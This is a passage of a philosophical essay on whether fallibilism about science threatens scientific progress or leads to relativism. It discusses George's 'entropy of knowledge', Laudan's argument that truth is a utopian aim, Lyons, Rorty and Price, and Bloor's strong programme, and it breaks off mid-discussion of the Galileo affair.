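# Whether scientific progress survives an emphasis on uncertainty and error

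## The objections and the accounts of science they target

Fallibilism is the view that any scientific claim, however well supported, could turn out to be false. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word in the late nineteenth century, and almost all philosophers who study knowledge now call themselves fallibilists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some writers on science go further. They hold that error and uncertainty are permanent, common and often useful features of research, and they want scientists and the public to think of science in those terms.

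Critics object that accounts of science that emphasize error discourage researchers, who may see little reason to spend years on a theory that will probably prove false. They also object that such accounts lead to relativism, which would mean that today's science is merely different from the science of 1700, not better. Much of the dispute depends on four notions that are easily confused.

### Fallibilism, scepticism, relativism and progress

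Norton (2025), in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism*, derives fallibilism from the way people learn from experience. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive inference, but they only make the conclusion of an inductive one more likely, as when we infer a general law from many observed cases. Even the strongest inductive support therefore leaves some possibility of error, though it may be tiny. That possibility does not make the conclusion false. Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, likewise argues that fallibilists regard scientific knowledge as provisional but do not deny that we have it.

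Scepticism is the view that we lack knowledge, or good reason for belief, in some domain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest version, that we know nothing.

Relativists hold that claims are justified only relative to an epistemic system, a set of standards and practices by which a community decides what is justified, and that there is no neutral ranking of such systems. So when two people disagree, both may be correct, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic relativism* (2017). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* adds that relativists characteristically deny that there is any vantage point outside all frameworks from which to settle the disagreement. Absolutism, the opposing view, holds that some standards or truths are independent of any epistemic system. Unlike sceptics, relativists allow that people have plenty of justified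 beliefs, each justified by the standards of some system.

Scientific progress is cognitive improvement in science over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) distinguishes it from bigger budgets and higher status for scientists. It also distinguishes progress from mere change, since a change is progress only if it makes science better by some standard. Philosophers disagree about what that standard should be.

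A household fault shows how these four things differ. The kitchen lights go out one evening, but the street lamps and the upstairs lights still work, so the owner concludes that the kitchen fuse has blown. A fallibilist can call that conclusion well supported while allowing that it may be wrong. A sceptic would say the owner has no good reason to believe in a blown fuse over any other cause. A relativist would say that the conclusion is justified by the standards of people who check wiring, that the belief of a neighbour who reads power cuts as omens is justified by other standards, and that no neutral standard ranks the two. The owner then opens the fuse box, finds the fuse intact and traces the fault to a loose wire. If the loose wire really is the cause, the owner has made progress by way of a mistake, because they now understand the fault better than before. If the owner had just grown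 bored with the fuse theory and taken up another, their belief would have changed without any progress.

### George's entropy of knowledge

George (2024), in *The "Entropy of Knowledge" (EoN)*, states a strong form of the view that critics have in mind, and then raises both of their complaints. George's central argument is that knowledge naturally tends towards disorder, uncertainty and false conclusions, by analogy with entropy. In thermodynamics, entropy measures disorder and tends to increase in an isolated system, while in information theory it measures how unpredictable a message is.

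George defines the entropy of knowledge as "a measure of the uncertainty, confusion, or misinformation" in a field. A high-entropy field has many competing theories, conflicting evidence and lines of research that lead nowhere, while a low-entropy field has a clear consensus, strong empirical support and a coherent theoretical framework. George's historical examples are the earth-centred universe, phlogiston (a substance chemists once thought was released by burning), the four humours of ancient medicine, and the centuries of argument over whether light consists of particles or waves. George argues that these episodes helped science as well as hindering it, because a failed hypothesis rules out a possibility and narrows the search. In George's view, research without wrong turns would be less efficient.

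Too much disorder still does harm. The public may stop trusting scientists who never seem to agree, and funders may waste money on dead ends. George therefore recommends a cycle of open and consolidating phases. Researchers first let ideas multiply with very little filtering, then test them hard and keep the most promising, which leaves an ordered body of knowledge for the next round to start from. Peer review, replication and preregistration (committing to a plan of analysis before seeing the data) help with the second phase. George likens the pattern to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which settled periods of research alternate with upheavals.

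Like George, the historian Liv Grjebine puts doubt at the centre of science but worries about where that might lead. In Scientific American's *Why Doubt Is Essential to Science*, Grjebine calls doubt "a feature, not a bug" and argues that teachers should cover failures as well as successes, but also warns of a relativism that treats science as one more claim in a marketplace of ideas.

Near the end of the paper, George concedes that the framework may look pessimistic or defeatist. Critics might say that it could undermine researchers' confidence and motivation, or that it leads to a relativism on which scientific progress is impossible. George replies in two sentences that the framework is not intended to deny progress. Its purpose is to give a more realistic picture of research and to point to strategies for coping with the difficulties.

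This is a statement of intent, and a critic could accept it and still think that the framework has relativist consequences. To answer the critic, George would have to specify what makes a later theory better than an earlier one and give some reason to expect the cycle to produce better theories. George does write elsewhere that science is self-correcting and progressive, and that by testing and revising their theories scientists gradually reduce the entropy of their understanding and arrive at more reliable models. That is the beginning of an explanation, but it doesn't show why a community would consolidate around a good theory when it could as easily consolidate around a fashionable one. George lists methods for catching errors but doesn't estimate how well they work, which is a matter for statistical models of research error. George may also mean that falling entropy amounts to progress,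 or reliably accompanies it, but a small calculation shows that it need not.

### What entropy measures

George treats entropy as a heuristic and leaves the development of a quantitative measure to future work, so any calculation has to add something to the paper. The natural candidate is the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. Suppose a community gives rival hypotheses the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, adding up to 1. The Shannon entropy of its opinion is

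*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

in units of bits. It is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability. With three hypotheses it reaches its maximum, about 1.58 bits, when each has a third.

Suppose specialists begin with one favourite hypothesis and two outsiders, then meet an anomaly, a result the favourite explains poorly. If they revise their probabilities by Bayes's rule, the shift in the second row below means that the anomaly was 13.5 times as probable under either outsider as under the favourite. In the third row, we assume that further tests settle the question in favour of the second hypothesis, which is the true one.

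| Stage | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis (true) | Third hypothesis | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anomaly | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |
| After the anomaly | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits |
| After further tests | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |

The anomaly nearly triples the field's entropy, bringing it close to the maximum for three hypotheses, but it also multiplies the probability of the true hypothesis by six. If movement of opinion towards the truth counts as an improvement, the field has improved despite the rise in entropy. Had the first hypothesis been true, the anomaly would have misled everybody, and entropy would have risen by exactly the same amount.

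The third row is awkward for George in a different way, because the entropy returns to its starting value after one full cycle of opening and consolidation. A historian who tracked only that number would record a disturbance and a recovery, but miss that the specialists had swapped a false theory for a true one. The formula depends on how the probabilities are spread, not on which hypothesis has which probability, so a confident consensus on a falsehood is also very orderly by this measure. With 0.98 on the first hypothesis and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy is only 0.16 bits, lower than at any stage in the table, even though the true hypothesis has almost no support.

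George could reply that the definition mentions misinformation as well as uncertainty, so a false consensus does count as high entropy. But uncertainty and misinformation can move in opposite directions, so no single number will track both. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because the specialists can work out their uncertainty from their own probabilities but cannot measure their misinformation without already knowing which hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between a step that is progressive and a step that seems progressive on the available evidence.

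The claim that science drifts towards disorder also looks weak in these terms. George counts every discarded theory as an increase in entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the point that failed hypotheses narrow the search. Shannon's measure supports the second description here. If the specialists rule out the third hypothesis just after the anomaly, their entropy falls from 1.57 to 0.99 bits. When a community uses Bayes's rule to update its probabilities for a fixed list of hypotheses, an observation cannot raise its entropy on average, with each possible result weighted by how probable the community thinks it is. A single surprising result can raise it, and so can inventing new hypotheses, which is the purpose of the open phase. Neither amounts to a natural tendency like the one in the second law of thermodynamics, which in any case concerns isolated systems, and scientists who run experiments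 are not isolated from the world they study.

None of this counts against fallibilism or the observation that scientists have often been wrong. The example shows that uncertainty and progress are separate quantities, so George cannot explain progress by pointing to falling uncertainty. Critics are also wrong to infer a lack of progress from uncertainty that persists or grows.

### The two objections as arguments

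George gives each objection less than a sentence. The objection about motivation can run as follows.

1. Error pervades research: scientists have often accepted false theories, and any present theory may be false.
2. So researchers cannot expect to reach the truth about their subject, or to recognise it if they do.
3. People keep up demanding work only when they expect to reach its goal and to recognise that they have reached it.
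4. So researchers who take the pervasiveness of error seriously will lose their motivation.

Fallibilism alone does not support the argument's first line, because fallibilism concerns the possibility of error and the first line concerns its frequency. Even if the first line is true, it does not establish all of the second. A fallible theory may still be true, and researchers may have excellent evidence for it without being certain. The argument's main addition to fallibilism is the third line, which is a claim about people. Read as psychology, it predicts how researchers behave, and evidence could count against it. It can also be read as a claim about what is reasonable. The philosopher Larry Laudan held that a rational goal must be one that people can reach and can recognise when they reach it, and he called goals that fail such tests utopian.

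Physicists have put the objection more forcefully than George does. Theocharis (2001), in *A Physicist Experiments With Physical Studies*, repeats a warning he and M. Psimopoulos published in 1986 that anyone who doubts that an objective reality exists "has no motivation to try to discover it". Steven Weinberg, in The New York Review of Books in 1998, thought that Kuhn's view of progress left a mystery: "Why does anyone bother?" These objections target views stronger than fallibilism. Theocharis and Psimopoulos were objecting to doubt that reality exists, and Weinberg to Kuhn's denial that successive theories come closer to the truth. In the same essay, Weinberg expects a better theory to replace the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, and describes experimentalists working hard to find data that conflict with it. Thinking that their best theory is at most a good approximation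 does not seem to have discouraged these physicists.

The objection about relativism needs one more step.

1. Error pervades research: scientists have often accepted false theories, and any present theory may be false.
2. So scientists are never certain which of two rival theories is true, or nearer the truth.
3. Without certainty, only a standard that holds independently of any epistemic system could rank the rivals.
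4. No such standard exists.
5. So no neutral ranking of theories exists, and nobody can say, except by the lights of one system, that later theories improve on earlier ones.

Here the addition is the denial of an independent standard. Popper saw that relativism needs such an addition. According to Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a guide to an essay that Popper added to *The Open Society*, he defined relativism as the claim that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because, even if there is, there is no rational way to choose. Neither reason follows from the fact that people make mistakes. The first is also hard to reconcile with that fact. Popper argues in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* that the idea of error involves the idea of an objective truth that we may fail to reach. A relativist can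 avoid this conflict by treating errors as failures by the standards of some system, but then concedes much less in the first line of the argument than it appears.

Weinberg reaches the relativist conclusion by a different argument. On his reading of Kuhn, scientific revolutions change the standards for judging theories along with the theories themselves, so no external standard remains and science has no privilege over astrology or creationism. This argument does not depend on how often scientists err, so someone could accept it and still think that scientists rarely make mistakes by the standards of their own day.

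A shorter argument goes straight from the lack of certainty to the conclusion that no claim ranks above any other. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (Norton, 2026) describes it as a pessimistic misreading of fallibilism, common in popular writing, on which we have no basis for affirming anything because we can never establish truth without risk of error. This sceptical conclusion follows only if support short of certainty counts for nothing. Someone who reasoned this way about the dark kitchen would have no more reason to suspect the fuse than an omen.

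The philosopher David Stove also pressed the charge, but he started from progress as a known fact. He observes in *Neutralizing Success-Words* that much more is known now than in 1580, and that a philosopher whose position makes this hard to admit is an irrationalist or a relativist, whatever they profess. Stove included Popper, who makes the discovery of true laws the aim of science but also holds that any universal law is as improbable as a contradiction. On Stove's reading, this makes the aim unattainable. George makes no claim that drastic and can admit without contradiction that knowledge has grown since 1580, but the entropy of knowledge doesn't explain what that growth consists of.

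## Whether researchers need to believe they can reach the truth

The motivation objection assumes that people keep up demanding work only if they expect to reach its goal and to know when they have. This conflates three questions, which can have different answers: what keeps researchers working, whether it is rational for them to aim at the truth, and whether science reaches it. A chemist who works long hours to win a prize may find a true theory, while an astrologer who loves the truth may get no nearer to it in a lifetime. Rechecking a table of old measurements may be rational even if nobody can bear to do it. Physicists who press the objection usually make a claim about psychology, whereas philosophers argue about rationality, and their argument would hold even if no researcher were discouraged.

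### Realism as a motive

Scientific realism is the view that science aims at truth about the world, including its unobservable parts, and that its successful theories are at least approximately true. The physicist Max Planck thought that great scientists needed something like this belief. In a 1908 lecture at Leiden, quoted in Howard (1991), he attacked Ernst Mach's view that theories are economical summaries of experience. Planck said that Copernicus, Kepler, Newton, Huygens and Faraday drew the strength to fight received opinion from a "rock solid belief" in the reality of their picture of the world, and least of all from economy. He feared that if Mach's principle of economy became central to the theory of knowledge, it might cripple the imagination of such people and halt progress.

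Mach made the same charge against realism, that it made physicists complacent. *The pragmatic turn in the scientific realism debate* (Boucher and Forbes, 2024) reports that he thought a realist knows only one view of a subject and "neither doubts nor tests".

Albert Einstein (1918) discussed scientists' motives in *Principles of Research* (also translated as *Motives for Research*), an address for Planck's sixtieth birthday. He imagined an angel driving out of the temple of science everyone who came for sport, ambition or practical gain. The few who remain, Planck among them, want to escape the dreariness of everyday life and their own shifting desires, and to make a simplified, intelligible picture of the world in which they can find peace. Einstein compared Planck's state of mind to that of a worshipper or a lover, and traced his patience to a longing to behold a "pre-established harmony"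 between nature and theory.

The philosopher Arthur Fine calls this side of Einstein's outlook "motivational realism". According to Howard, Fine sees Einstein's realism more as a programme for building theories of a certain kind than as a doctrine about how theories fit reality, and thinks its psychological force may have been its most important feature.

The address does not fully support the critics of fallibilism. Einstein grants that, in theory, any number of systems of physics might be equally well justified, though he adds that in practice one has always proved superior. He ends by wishing Planck luck in uniting quantum theory with electrodynamics and mechanics, which nobody had yet done. Einstein therefore portrays Planck as longing for an order in nature, which is different from expecting to recognise the final theory when it arrives. He also admits that the angel would expel many,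 perhaps most, of the temple's builders, and insists only that they could not have built it alone.

Planck's list of heroes is weak evidence too, because it contains only winners. Howard thinks motivational realism explains why Einstein, later in his career, kept pursuing his own programme for physics, to the dismay of his colleagues, when most of them had already settled on quantum mechanics. That programme did not succeed, despite his conviction. Howard also suggests that realism mattered most to the first generation of theoretical physicists, who had to win a place for their discipline, and that positivist talk, closer to Mach's view, was more common in the next. That younger generation did much to create quantum mechanics, so realist conviction can hardly be necessary for hard and successful research.

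According to *Motivational Realism* (2022), Pierre Duhem, a physicist and philosopher of the same period, thought that scientific reasoning leads straight to antirealism, while intuition motivates a kind of realism but doesn't justify it.

Thomas Kuhn and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a more practical account of why conviction helps. In a 1963 essay on the function of dogma in research, Kuhn argued that scientists learn to treat one framework as settled and that their resistance to new ideas benefits science. People who take a framework for granted can spend years on detailed problems that would otherwise look pointless. Because they know what to expect, they also notice when something goes wrong. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described how most physicists ignored Dayton Miller's measurements of the 1920s, which seemed to conflict with relativity, and trusted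 that they would prove mistaken. Later physicists traced Miller's results to temperature differences in his apparatus. If his contemporaries had expected every theory to collapse soon, they might have dropped relativity too early.

This is a better argument for the objection than Planck's, because it explains how constant attention to error could damage research without making anyone unhappy. But neither Kuhn's argument nor Polanyi's requires committed scientists to be certain or even right. Kuhn's scientists eventually abandon the frameworks they were attached to, and Polanyi wanted to hold firmly to his beliefs while knowing that they might be false. Such commitment would be harder to combine with the stronger thought that one's theory is *probably* false.

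Historians could in principle check whether realists make better researchers. Fine doubted that philosophy alone could settle the question, since realists and antirealists can each find practical reasons for using any method that works. The philosopher Robin Hendry replied that the two groups might still differ in what they do well. Boucher and Forbes describe one attempt to check this historically, Forbes's own comparison of three traditions in nineteenth-century electrodynamics, and say nobody has taken the approach further.

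### Laudan's argument that truth is a utopian aim

The argument about rationality needs no evidence about anyone's mood. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, argues as follows.

1. It is irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to achieve it, could not recognise that we had achieved it, and could not even tell whether we were getting closer.
2. The goal of finding true scientific theories has all three defects.
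3. So if science aims at true theories, science is irrational.

Laudan says that we have no compelling reason to think any scientific theory, past or present, is true or even likely to be true. Many philosophers had retreated to the weaker aim of truthlikeness, which is how close a theory comes to the whole truth about its subject, even if the theory is false. Laudan answers that nobody has a plausible criterion for telling which of two theories is closer.

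Laudan assumed that science is rational and concluded that it must aim at something other than truth, namely solving problems. A critic who thinks that truth is the only aim worth having can use the same premises to conclude that researchers have no good reason to carry on, though Laudan did not want them to give up. He accepted that theories make true or false claims about unobservable things, and called himself a realist in that limited sense. But he thought we may never have grounds for saying which of those claims are true.

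In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan distinguished three ways in which a goal can be utopian:

- A *demonstrably utopian* goal is one that logic or the laws of nature rule out. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, cites his example of wanting to be in two places at once.
- A *semantically utopian* goal is one that its advocates cannot state clearly. Laudan thought that simplicity and elegance were often goals of this kind.
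- An *epistemically utopian* goal may be clear and achievable, but its advocates have no criterion for telling when they have achieved it. Laudan put the goal of building up a body of true theories here.

Laudan thinks that searching for true theories is like trying to hum the tune Julius Caesar hummed on his tenth birthday. The goal is clear enough, and someone might even achieve it, but they would have no idea how to go about it, could never find out whether they had succeeded, and couldn't tell a close attempt from a distant one.

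Under the 1981 version of the rule, a goal is unreasonable only if it has all three defects, so one could defend truth as a goal by showing that we can sometimes tell when we are getting closer to it. The 1984 version, which Cíntora quotes in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, is stricter. For a goal to be unreasonable, it is enough that it is one "whose realization we could not recognize even if we had achieved it".

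The authority of the rule is also in doubt. The philosopher Harvey Siegel objected that we can discover by investigation that an aim is utopian, but not that we ought to avoid utopian aims. Freedman defends Laudan by saying that we can find the rule in scientific practice. But then the rule holds only for the scientific traditions that follow it, and it is hard to use against Planck and Einstein, because their pursuit of an underlying reality is part of scientific practice.

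### Lyons's competitor thesis

Laudan's case that we cannot recognise the truth relies heavily on the history of failed theories. In *The Problem of Deep Competitors and the Pursuit of Epistemically Utopian Truths*, Lyons (2011) gives an argument that would apply even to a science that had no failed theories in its past. His competitor thesis is that any theory we may favour has competitors whose approximate truth we cannot justifiably deny.

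Lyons gives a method for constructing competitors to a favoured theory *T*. Each competitor describes a deeper world that is nothing like the one in *T*, and adds a condition *C* that makes observable things behave roughly as *T* predicts for as long as *C* holds. *C* might be a stage in the expansion of the universe, or a threshold that some quantity has only just crossed. For instance, if *T* treats the behaviour of electric charge as a basic law, a competitor could say that nothing resembling charge exists at the deepest level, and that the familiar regularities are a side effect that will vanish when our galaxy leaves its present surroundings. No observation so far has ruled this out, because our data cover only a tiny part of the universe over a tiny part of its history.

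This creates two problems for anyone who thinks science aims at truth. First, scientists routinely ignore such competitors, and a person who wanted only the truth would seem to have no reason to do so. Second, if one of the competitors might well be true, we cannot say that replacing an older theory with *T* brought us nearer to the truth.

A fallibilist can reply that failing to rule out a theory is very different from having reason to take it seriously. Suppose a physicist gives *T* a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among sixty incompatible competitors, giving each a probability of 0.01. The physicist can deny each competitor with 99 per cent confidence. *T* is forty times as probable as any of them, so the physicist can sensibly work on it while thinking it is probably false.

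Lyons can ask where the forty-to-one advantage comes from. By Bayes's rule, evidence *E* changes the relative standing of *T* and a competitor *D* as follows:

P(*T* | *E*) / P(*D* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | *D*)] × [P(*T*) / P(*D*)]

If *D* predicts the evidence exactly as well as *T* does, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds. *T*'s advantage must then come from something else, such as its simplicity or the contrived look of *D*. Lyons argues that we may not use simplicity as a guide to truth unless we can show that the world is simple, and that a contrived theory may still be true. But anyone who predicts that bread will nourish people tomorrow also prefers a simple regularity to a contrived one that fits the past equally well. Lyons's standard would call much ordinary learning from experience into question, which is a reason to doubt the standard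 but doesn't prove that simple theories about unobservable things tend to be true.

### Recognising the truth and hoping for it

The philosopher Howard Sankey disputes Laudan's claim that we cannot recognise success in reaching the truth. He holds that we can have theoretical knowledge, and that we may have indirect and fallible evidence that the methods of science lead to the truth. Many other goals are sensible even though the evidence of success is fallible. A householder who blames a loose wire for the kitchen lights failing cannot be certain of the diagnosis, but can tighten the wire and see whether the lights come on.

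Astronomy shows what such evidence about a method might look like. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers who searched for it with a telescope found Neptune. He later used the same reasoning to infer a planet called Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Both results are evidence about the method, though fallible evidence.

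Sankey's reply would refute Laudan's argument if Laudan had demanded certainty. But Laudan made the stronger claim that we have no good reason at all to think theories true or probable, so the dispute depends on the historical record. Sankey's reply also works less well for unobservable things such as quarks, because we cannot check the inference by observing them directly. The indirect evidence for them has to come from further predictions, and Lyons designs his competing theories to match those predictions.

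Cíntora accepts for the sake of argument that we may never reach the truth, but denies that this makes the pursuit irrational. People strive for justice, wisdom and self-knowledge without expecting to attain them fully. We admire Socrates for dying rather than giving up his integrity, yet under Laudan's rule he would be a fool. Cíntora adds that we cannot replace an ideal with something more modest, because we cannot say in advance how much self-knowledge or truth would be enough. He also objects that Laudan does not distinguish impossible goals from very difficult ones, so under his theory a Soviet dissident of the 1950s would be irrational.

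Cíntora takes the opposite view from the critics on motivation. He thinks that striving for a valuable ideal can give people lasting self-respect even though they can only approach it, and he speculates that aiming at truth motivates scientific communities. He offers no data for this.

Admiration doesn't settle what is rational, as Cíntora more or less concedes, and his comparisons are imperfect. We can usually tell that a country has become less unjust, even if perfect justice is out of reach, but Laudan denies that we can tell whether a theory has moved closer to the truth. Cíntora replies that we can approach an ideal by eliminating what it is not, as Popper recommended. That works well when there are few candidates. If a theory has unlimited competitors, though, eliminating one leaves as many as before, and brings us no closer to the truth unless we have some reason to think that the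 one we eliminated was among the more likely.

Charles Sanders Peirce thought inquirers could rationally act on the hope of success without evidence that they would succeed. In an 1869 essay, he compared the inquirer to someone in a life-and-death struggle. If that person is too weak to win, it makes no difference what they do, so the only assumption on which they can act rationally is the hope of success. Peirce later applied the idea to single questions, arguing that to investigate a question is to hope that it has an answer and that enough inquiry would find it.

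A fallibilist can reasonably hope to reach the truth while thinking that she will probably fail. She also doesn't need to be able to recognise success, just as a parent can reasonably hope that a child will flourish long after the parent's death. But hope alone is no reason to prefer one method to another. Somebody who hoped to find Caesar's tune would still have no reason to hum one note rather than another, so Peirce also needs some connection between what researchers do and the truth they hope for.

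### Narrower aims

Lyons tries to provide that connection. He starts from Nicholas Rescher's idea that a goal we can never knowingly reach may still be worth pursuing for its side effects. Someone who strives for perfect health may live longer and feel better without ever knowing whether their health is perfect. Rescher thought that the idea of truth helps science by keeping us dissatisfied with our present theories. Lyons objects that contrasting our theories with the truth doesn't make truth a goal. A retired person may compare their career with one they might have had without pursuing that other career. The idea of truth alone may prompt researchers to act, but it doesn't help them choose between theories.

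So Lyons gives science a narrower aim, which is to find more true statements whose truth carries through a chain of deductions into correct reports of specific experiences. In *Toward a Purely Axiological Scientific Realism*, Lyons (2005) gives the example of astronomers who combine a true theory of planetary motion with a false count of the bodies pulling on a planet. Their prediction is false because the wrong count keeps the theory's truth from reaching it. Correcting the count gives them a true prediction. By the same standard, the contemporaries of Democritus had good reason not to accept his atomism, because even if it was true, nobody could yet connect it with predictions. Scientists can set aside the deep competitors for the same reason, without pretending to know that they are false.

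To achieve the narrower aim, a change of theory must improve accuracy and consistency without reducing the range of phenomena covered, and researchers can check whether it does. Passing these tests shows only that the change has brought those improvements, which a false theory can also bring. Lyons allows that the aim itself may be epistemically utopian, but suggests that the accuracy and breadth it brings can justify pursuing it.

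Laudan could fairly ask why researchers shouldn't just aim at accuracy and breadth. Lyons answers that the aim he proposes explains why these virtues belong together, rather than leaving them as a miscellaneous list. That is a good reason for a philosopher to describe science as seeking truth, but a weaker reason for a tired researcher to keep working.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirical adequacy rather than truth about unobservable things. A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, many realists equate accepting a theory with believing that it is at least approximately true. For van Fraassen, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working with it, using its concepts and looking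 to it for explanations, but need not believe that its unobservable entities exist.

Distinguishing commitment to a theory from belief in it helps answer Kuhn and Polanyi, since the benefits they describe seem to come from the commitment. A physicist can spend ten years working out the details of a theory, and notice its anomalies, while remaining agnostic about whether its particles exist. Psychologists would need to study whether people find agnosticism as sustaining as belief.

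However, Laudan's rule is also a problem for van Fraassen's aim of empirical adequacy. An empirically adequate theory must be right about every observable event, including those in the distant past and future, so nobody could check that a theory meets this standard. Lyons calls it "empirical perfection" and thinks it faces problems much like those of truth. If recognising success means verifying it completely, the rule excludes almost any general aim, even a correct account of the tides. If good but fallible evidence is enough, van Fraassen's aim passes, and so does truth for anyone who thinks evidence can support claims about unobservable things. The rule therefore adds little to the older dispute about what evidence can support.

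### Rorty and Price on truth as a goal

Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist, accepted that we can aim at something only if we could recognise it once we had it, and he drew a more radical conclusion from this than Laudan did. He argued that we can recognise when we have justified a belief to a particular audience, but we have no further test of whether it is true. He concluded that the only goal we can work towards is justification, to our present audience and then to larger and better-informed ones. He thought the word "true" still had a cautionary use. We can call a belief justified but perhaps not true to warn that a future audience may have objections nobody has thought of.

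The philosopher Huw Price replied, in a 2003 article called *Truth as Convenient Friction*, that truth has a practical role that justification cannot fill. He imagined a community whose members criticise one another for insincerity and for poor support but have no further standard of correctness. Suppose two of its laboratories date the same bone, one to 30,000 years ago and the other to 40,000, and each has reasoned impeccably from its own measurements. Both have met every standard they recognise, so neither has a reason to suspect a mistake just because their results differ. We would say that at least one laboratory is mistaken, and both would recheck their samples because they disagree. Price calls this effect friction, and thinks that without it differences of opinion would slide past each other as differences of taste do.

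Rorty could answer that a laboratory that wants to persuade ever larger audiences will want to persuade its rival too. But the laboratory could also get a friendlier audience by no longer inviting its rival to conferences. The norm of truth gives it a reason to take the rival's result seriously even if nobody else is paying attention to that result.

Price treats truth as a standard for judging claims, and people can follow a standard without ever being certain that they have met it. The two laboratories have a reason to look for a contaminated sample even if they don't know the bone's real age and never expect to know it for certain. Price did not try to show that looking will bring them nearer to the right date. That depends on how good their methods are.

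## The case for relativism about scientific knowledge

Nobody can judge a laboratory's methods without using some further method. Relativists think this checking always ends in the standards of some community, never in a standard outside all communities. The best-known relativists about science, Barry Barnes and David Bloor, developed their position at the University of Edinburgh in the 1970s. Neither was hostile to science. Barnes had been a research chemist, and Bloor had trained in mathematics and experimental psychology. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor said this training shaped how they thought about knowledge.

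### Bloor's argument that there is no middle ground

Bloor defines relativism as the denial of absolutism. He describes absolute knowledge as "perfect, unchanging, and unqualified by limitations of time, space, and perspective" (quoted by the philosopher Kusch in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*).

1. Absolute knowledge would be certain, exact and never in need of revision.
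2. Scientific knowledge is conjectural, partial and open to revision, and its theories are right only to some degree of approximation.
3. So scientific knowledge is not absolute.
4. Anyone who denies that knowledge is absolute is a relativist.
5. So anyone who accepts this picture of science is a relativist.

According to Stump's *Fallibilism versus Relativism in the Philosophy of Science* (2021), Bloor repeated in 2020 that rejecting absolutes is necessary and sufficient for relativism, with no middle ground. If so, the critics are right that an emphasis on error leads to relativism, and George is already a relativist. Bloor would not mean this as an accusation. He thinks it silly to say that anything goes, or that a claim can be true for you but not for me.

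Bloor's idea of the absolute combines certainty with independence from any point of view, which weakens the argument. Suppose a surveyor estimates that a mountain is 4,800 metres high, give or take ten. The estimate is open to revision, but whether the height falls within that range does not seem to depend on anybody's standards. If "absolute" means certain and exact, the surveyor's knowledge isn't absolute, but it doesn't follow that its justification is relative to an epistemic system. If "absolute" means independent of any epistemic system, the fourth step is true, but the fallibility of science no longer supports the third step. Stump argues that a fallibilist can reject all absolutes and still judge some systems better than others.

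Bloor therefore needs a separate argument that standards of justification are local. His main one, which his colleagues share, is that historians and sociologists have traced the credibility of every system of belief to local and contingent causes. He also argues that people cannot get outside their own brains, senses and culture to compare their standards with anything absolute.

### The strong programme

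Bloor called the Edinburgh approach the strong programme and set out its rules in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Sociologists should be impartial, explaining true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones. They should also be symmetrical, using the same types of cause to explain both. Bloor was opposing the habit of explaining true beliefs by the evidence and false ones by prejudice or social pressure.

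Le Verrier predicted both Neptune and Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. A historian who ignored Bloor's rule might say that astronomers believed in Neptune because it was there and in Vulcan because they deferred to a famous man. A historian who followed the rule would look in both cases at the astronomers' confidence in Newton's theory, Le Verrier's reputation and observers' reports, including an 1859 claim to have seen Vulcan crossing the sun. That historian could still count Neptune itself among the causes of its sightings. As Kusch points out in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, Bloor expects non-social causes to help produce belief.

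An absolutist could follow this rule too, but Barnes and Bloor went further in 1982 by denying that there are any "context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality". Kusch has heard defenders of the programme argue that the denial must be true because it has worked so well as a tool of research. That is a poor argument because a false assumption can still be useful, just as a detective may solve more cases by suspecting everyone at first.

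### Five elements of relativism in the Galileo affair

In a 2016 paper that Stump summarises, Kusch listed five essential elements of relativism: dependence, plurality, exclusiveness, notional confrontation and symmetry. Richard Rorty made a standard example of the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Roberto Bellarmine over whether the earth moves round the sun, and this dispute illustrates all five.

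Bellarmine did look through a telescope, contrary to the popular story that he preferred the Bible and refused. He wrote in April 1611 that he had seen "some very marvellous things" through one, and he asked the mathematicians of the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, draws on historians to show how much Bellarmine and Galileo shared. Both took the Bible to be the word of God, both thought that a proof in natural philosophy could require a figurative reading of a passage about nature, and both accepted that nobody had yet proved Copernicus right. They disagreed about claims that might be provable but that nobody had proved. Bellarmine held that the literal reading of the Bible should stand in the meantime, while Galileo wanted the Church to suspend judgement. Bellarmine also probably thought that Copernicus could not be proved right.

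*Dependence* is the claim that a belief is justified or unjustified only relative to an epistemic system. Bellarmine's belief in a stationary earth was reasonable by standards that gave weight to the Church Fathers and Aristotle's physics. The case for Copernicus was strong by Galileo's standards, which allowed mathematical astronomers to help settle what really moves.

*Plurality* means that there are, have been or could be several such systems. Kusch lists ten propositions that Bellarmine accepted and Galileo denied, and ten that both accepted. He thinks it is strained to say that people who disagreed this much were using the same system.

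Systems show *exclusiveness* when they imply opposite answers to the same question, as these two did about the motion of the earth. They can also exclude each other because their concepts are too different for the same question to arise in both. An Aristotelian might ask whether the moon's motion is natural or forced, and a modern physicist could not choose either answer.

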